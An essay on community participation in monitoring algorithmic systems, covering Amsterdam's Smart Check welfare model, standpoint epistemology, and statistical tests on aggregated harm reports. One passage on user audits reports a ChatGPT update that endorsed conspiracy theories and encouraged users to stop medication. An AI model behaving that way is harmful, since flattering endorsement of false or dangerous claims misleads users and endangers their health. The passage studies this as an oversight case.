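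Elected bodies and regulators can weigh the interests of people who never deal with the system directly, such as taxpayers. Voters can remove politicians who choose badly, and regulators can compel an organisation to hand over documents. But elected bodies and regulators both depend on someone telling them in time. Amsterdam's councillors learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, and the British data protection regulator learned of the bias in police face searches more than a year after police chiefs did.

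### Standpoint theory and testimonial injustice

Two ideas from philosophy support giving affected people a larger role. The first, standpoint theory, holds that people in a disadvantaged position can come to understand parts of society that are hard to see from a comfortable one. Nancy Hartsock's essay "The Feminist Standpoint" (1983) adapted the idea from Marx, who thought that workers could understand capitalism better than owners could. Hartsock argued that women's work, paid and unpaid, could be a similar source of understanding. People achieve this understanding by analysing their situation together, usually while trying to change it, rather than gaining it automatically from their position.

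Sandra Harding turned the idea into advice for researchers in "Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology" (1992). If everyone in a research community shares an assumption, ordinary checks by colleagues will not expose it. Harding therefore wanted researchers to start from the lives of marginalised people and to examine their own assumptions as closely as their data. For a welfare model, this would mean asking applicants what an investigation does to them before choosing which error to measure.

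One objection is that people in the same position disagree. A single mother and a single man who are both on benefits may want different things from the same model, and neither speaks for the other. Another objection is what the philosopher Louise Antony called the bias paradox. If nobody can be impartial, it is hard to criticise officials for being partial, or to explain why someone else's partial view is better. Alison Wylie's "Why Standpoint Matters" (2003) gives the most convincing reply. Wylie denies that any group automatically knows better, and treats whether a social position helps people understand a particular subject as a question to settle case by case. On that reading, welfare recipients have a strong claim to know how an investigation harms them, but a weaker claim to know the model's false positive rate.

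The second idea is testimonial injustice, which Miranda Fricker defines in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) as prejudice leading a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury will not believe a Black defendant despite clear evidence of his innocence. Testimonial injustice wrongs the speaker and deprives the hearer of knowledge. Prejudice can also keep certain people from being asked for their account at all.

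A hearer who makes an honest mistake about a speaker's reliability commits no testimonial injustice, and Fricker's theory gives no reason to accept every complaint as true. Her remedy is for hearers to notice and correct for their own prejudice. Elizabeth Anderson objected in 2012 that this asks too much of individuals, who are often unaware of their prejudices. She argued that institutions need procedures that do not depend on anyone's good character. A rule that officials must answer each objection in writing is one such procedure.

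### What Amsterdam's welfare recipients said

Amsterdam already had a body for consulting recipients, the Participation Council. The ordinance that created it, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), allowed up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for clients of the welfare department serving in a personal capacity, and the rest were for organisations representing clients. The council could advise on any policy affecting clients, whether or not the city had asked. The city executive had to explicitly consider the advice but did not have to follow it.

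City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told the journalists that the council wanted to know whether the model was to their advantage or disadvantage. The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

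The council gave several reasons, which openresearch.amsterdam summarises. It thought that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory and that the city was processing too much personal data to find a few irregularities. It also objected that the city used algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. According to the letter, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which made the model "disproportionate".

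If 3% of the pilot's 1,582 applications were fraudulent, about 47 were, so at most 12% of the 408 applications the model flagged could have been fraudulent. This calculation is somewhat unfair to the city, because the model was also meant to find honest mistakes that affect a payment. But it supports the council's point that most of the people investigated would not be fraudsters, however good the model was.

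The city followed some of the advice. It dropped age, reduced the number of variables and took more care to show that it was handling personal data responsibly. It did not stop the project, and the council ended its involvement about six months after the first presentation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later told the journalists that the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system.

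Fricker's idea helps to interpret this remark, but one remark is poor evidence of prejudice. Calling an objection emotional is a common way to avoid answering it. The council's letter, however, contained arguments about discrimination, privacy and proportion, and the city accepted one of them in full when it dropped age as a variable. The published accounts fit a simpler explanation, that the city believed the council about which variables were harmful but did not think the council was entitled to decide whether to build the model.

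Events partly supported the council. The city found bias in its first large test, two months after the letter, and again in the pilot. Van der Vliet was not surprised, and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. But the council had not predicted which groups would fare worse, and neither published account mentions the city asking it which groups to test. A body that included parents on benefits might have suggested testing whether parents fared worse.

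openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the development phase. That is true of the variables. It is less clear that the advice led to the model's withdrawal, because the alderman stopped the project twenty months later, after the pilot had failed. The public entry in the Algorithm Register doesn't mention the council's objection.

### Combining individual reports

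Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a method called aggregated individual reporting, which collects accounts from more people than a council does, but in less depth. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience at any time. An administrator combines the reports, looks for patterns and takes an agreed action when a pattern is strong enough. The administrator also decides who counts as affected. For a chatbot, that could include users' relatives as well as users, and for a hospital tool, patients as well as staff.

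A developer that collects reports on its own system can correct faults directly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside group that collects them has no reason to hide the results, but it knows less about the system and can act only through publicity, courts or regulators. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Existing complaint systems often don't analyse reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond to the customer. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing them together.

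An earlier companion paper by Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turns the proposal into a statistical test for unequal harm. The administrator needs to know what share of the affected population each group makes up, for example from a bank's loan applications. It then tests whether

*group's share of reports > β × group's share of the affected population*

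The number β sets how much over-representation the administrator will tolerate. If a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and β is 1.5, the alarm sounds when there is good evidence that more than 30% of reports come from that group.

One version of the test is a running bet, like the one described earlier for hospitals. In this example, each report from the group multiplies the score by 1.7, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.7. An administrator who monitors ten groups and accepts a 5% risk of any false alarm sets the alarm level at 200. If half of all reports come from the group, the score reaches 200 after about 60 reports.

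If only 40% of reports come from the group, these multipliers are too extreme and the score will slowly shrink. The actual method therefore adjusts the size of the bet after every report. With the best bet size, an alarm would take about 235 reports. Alarms take much longer for small groups: one that makes up 2% of applicants and 4% of reports is over-represented to the same degree, but an alarm would take about 3,400 reports.

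### A test on vaccine reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on a known case. Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Doctors first noticed cases in early 2021, and later studies confirmed which group was most affected. The researchers ran the myocarditis reports from VAERS, the US database for suspected vaccine side effects, through the test in the order they arrived. For each of 29 groups defined by age, sex or both, they compared the group's share of reports with its share of vaccinated people. They accepted a 10% risk of any false alarm.

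| Tolerance (β) | Alarm for men aged 18 to 29 | Alarm for boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 241 reports (8 May 2021) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

These results are for the betting version. A simpler test, which counts reports and relies on a large-sample approximation, would have raised an alarm for young men after 34 reports, on 22 February. A stricter counting test would have needed 69 reports. The researchers also shuffled the reports 100 times to see how much the order mattered. With β at 2, the simpler test raised an alarm within 100 reports in every shuffle, the betting version in about 80 of them and the stricter test in about 20.

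This is good evidence that the arithmetic works on real reports, but weaker evidence that the method would have found the problem first, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. A search across every possible side effect would need a stricter threshold and more reports. The researchers also had to estimate the number of vaccinated people in each combination of age and sex, by assuming that age and sex were unrelated.

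Vaccine reporting is an easy case in other ways. Doctors and manufacturers must report certain events to VAERS, so the system does not depend only on patients who know about it. Doctors can also diagnose myocarditis, whereas a rejected loan applicant can rarely tell a wrong decision from a correct one. The companion paper includes a second test on mortgage decisions, where the method found groups known to suffer discrimination. That test relied on several assumptions about who would report, so it does not show how real applicants would behave.

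### When the people harmed most report least

The number of reports equals the number of people harmed multiplied by the share of them who report it. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit, 2,000 of them from group A. In every row below, the system harms 5% of the other 8,000 applicants, or 400 people, and a fifth of them report it, which gives 80 reports. The system harms 10% of group A in the first three rows and 5% in the last.

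| Group A's situation | People harmed in A | Share of them who report | Reports from A | A's share of all reports | Compared with its 20% of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed twice as often, reports equally often | 200 | 20% | 40 | 33% | 1.67 times |
| Harmed twice as often, reports half as often | 200 | 10% | 20 | 20% | 1.00 times |
| Harmed twice as often, reports a quarter as often | 200 | 5% | 10 | 11% | 0.56 times |
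| Harmed equally often, reports twice as often | 100 | 40% | 40 | 33% | 1.67 times |

In the second row, group A looks the same as everyone else, and more reports won't help because its share will stay at 20%. In the third row, the group looks safer than average. The first and last rows produce identical reports, although the system harms group A more in only one of them.

Dai and colleagues address the problem with a limit on how far reporting may differ. Their report-to-incidence ratio is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If a group's ratio is at most *b* times the population's, then

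*group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b*

If no group over-reports by more than 25% (*b* = 1.25) and a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, that group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. The administrator can't tell from the reports alone whether *b* is 1.25 or 3, and so has to justify the limit with other evidence.

An alarm can therefore be informative, but the absence of one is not evidence that a system is safe. Under-reporting is also likely where it would do the most damage. Someone who depends on a welfare office may not want to complain about it, and someone who reads Dutch poorly may never find the form. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite studies showing that groups often reported at different rates in existing reporting systems.

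### Outreach, interviews and advocates

Outreach is meant to raise reporting where it is low. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from openresearch.amsterdam, describes interviews that the group Digital Rights House held in Amsterdam's parks and community centres in May 2023 to reach residents who would not have thought to attend a meeting about algorithms. According to the guidelines, such interviews reach a more diverse public but are hard to do on a large scale.

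Outreach can also create a false alarm. If a campaign raises group A's reporting rate in the second row of the table from 10% to 20%, the group's share of reports rises from 20% to 33%. The harm was already there, but the system appears to have become worse. An administrator should record the date and place of each campaign and avoid treating a change in reports that follows a campaign as drift.

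Random follow-up interviews don't depend on anyone coming forward, because the administrator draws names from all applicants and asks them what happened. The interviews can be used to estimate what share of people who suffer harm report it, but only with a very large sample. Among 300 people from group A, about 30 would have suffered harm and three of them would have reported it. With so few people, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

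Using the interviews to measure the harm itself is more efficient. By the earlier formula for hospitals, about 435 completed interviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 5%. A large city could afford that once a year. People who distrust the office may refuse to talk to it, so an independent organisation should conduct the interviews and publish each group's refusal rate.

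Advocates can report for people who are unable or afraid to do so. Henk Kroon, who assists recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, told the journalists that a system like Smart Check could let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls". An adviser who sees dozens of clients may notice that the same problem keeps recurring. But one busy advice centre can fill a database with reports from a single neighbourhood, and the test's guarantee against false alarms depends on reports arriving independently. The form should therefore record both the reporter and the person affected, and the administrator should count each affected person once.

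### Audits led by users and communities

Some groups have collected evidence without being invited to. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe RegretsReporter, a browser extension that the Mozilla Foundation used to gather reports from YouTube users in 2020 and 2021. Videos that people regretted watching came disproportionately from YouTube's recommendations, and people who did not speak English were the most seriously affected. A test run only in English would have missed that difference. YouTube responded publicly to the study but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

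Ride-hailing drivers achieved more with FairFare, which combines drivers' pay records to show how much they earn on average and whether companies underpay them. Drivers used the figures to organise, and the figures directly affected legislation. Pay records are also harder to dispute than reports of regretted videos, which are matters of opinion. In both projects, the participants may not be typical. People who install an extension to report problems probably differ from other viewers, and drivers who join FairFare may differ from those who don't.

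Users also audit systems informally. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and people began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Users had noticed a problem that the company's own tests missed. But this fault was easy to publicize on social media because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Dai and colleagues contrast it with reports on Reddit of users developing delusions over weeks of conversation, which did not bring as quick and public a response. Reports of a fault that affects a few hundred benefit applicants are even less likely to spread online.

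Most research on user-led audits consists of small case studies. These support the claim that users find problems developers have missed, but provide little evidence of how often those problems occur. Audit projects are also hard to sustain. UberCheats, another extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists, and many outside audits depend on foundation grants.

### Objections to consultation

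Organisations can consult people to make a decision look legitimate after they have already taken it. Amsterdam's record on this is mixed. The city explained the model in detail and changed it in response to advice, which it would not have needed to do just for show. But it consulted the council two years into the project, continued after the council told it to stop, and later presented the process as a success for participation. A simple test of sincerity is whether the organisation said beforehand which decisions the advice could change. The city's guidelines call for saying so, and the council's members wanted to discuss a question that the city seems to have regarded as closed.

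Consultation also takes time from people who may have little to spare. Under the 2015 ordinance, members received only an allowance for expenses. They had four weeks to answer a request for advice, which could be extended once by up to four weeks, and the city could ignore advice that arrived later. Even eight weeks is short for volunteers who have to understand a statistical model while managing on a low income. An organisation could pay the people it consults and fund a statistician who works for them rather than for the project.

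The most difficult objection is that a few people speak for many. If the council's 15 members had been drawn at random from Amsterdam's welfare recipients, who numbered about 35,000 at the end of 2024, there would have been a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that a given group making up 5% of recipients had no member on the council. Members are not a random sample, and people willing to attend meetings may differ from those who are not. The Dutch article *Aansluiten bij de paradigmashift* argues that municipalities unintentionally exclude residents from policy in this way, and recommends easier ways to take part.

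In "Being-in-the-Room Privilege" (2020), Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a related criticism of standpoint theory in practice. Deferring to whichever member of a disadvantaged group is present, Táíwò argues, often means deferring to its better-off members, because others never get into the room. This is a good reason to combine a council with random interviews, which reach people who would never apply for a seat. Consulting nobody would be worse, because the officials and consultants who would then decide are even less representative of welfare recipients.

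Amsterdam changed its own system for other reasons. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. There was no formal replacement for about a year, during which elected councillors took their final decision on Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then created a successor with six to twelve members, more staff support and six weeks to give advice.

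The new rules bar former members, including those of the old council, to give others a turn. This spreads the burden and prevents a few people from holding seats for decades, but it also excludes everyone who learned how to question Smart Check. In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened the council to former clients and people with relevant expertise, with a target of at least six members who are clients or represent them. The city executive appoints the members, and the council can still only advise.

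### Raising a concern, choosing the measure, stopping the system

Much of the disagreement about participation comes from treating three separate powers as one. The power to raise a concern should be the most widely shared. Letting applicants, relatives, advocates and staff report problems takes little effort, and a mistaken report does limited harm if someone checks the reported pattern before acting. But reporting achieves little if nobody responds, so the administrator should publish what it found and what it did.

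Whoever chooses what is measured often decides what anyone can find. VAERS reports do not include race or ethnicity, so Dai, Gradu and colleagues could not test for differences between ethnic groups. If Amsterdam had collected complaints about Smart Check on a form that didn't ask about children, those complaints would not have revealed the problem for parents. Affected people and frontline staff are the best source on which harms and groups to monitor. Statisticians should then work out how many cases each comparison needs and say openly which comparisons are impossible. Affected people and frontline staff should also help choose the fairness measure, because that choice is a judgment about justice that can't be settled by calculation. Amsterdam made such a judgment when it decided to share wrongful investigations equally between groups.

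Stopping a system affects more people than those who complain about it. When Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check, applicants went back to caseworkers who had their own biases. Someone has to weigh the complaints against the effects of stopping and answer for the result, which is a reason to leave the final decision to elected politicians or to a regulator acting under the law. Critics without that power can easily be overruled. Researchers have called on the COA, the Dutch agency for asylum seekers, to stop experimenting with GeoMatch, an algorithm that matches refugees to municipalities. The COA intends to expand its use anyway, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*.

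A city could give affected people more than an advisory role without giving them a veto. A formal objection from a recipients' council could suspend a project until elected councillors had debated it and voted in public. In Amsterdam, this rule would have brought Smart Check before the councillors in March 2022, a year before they heard of the pilot.
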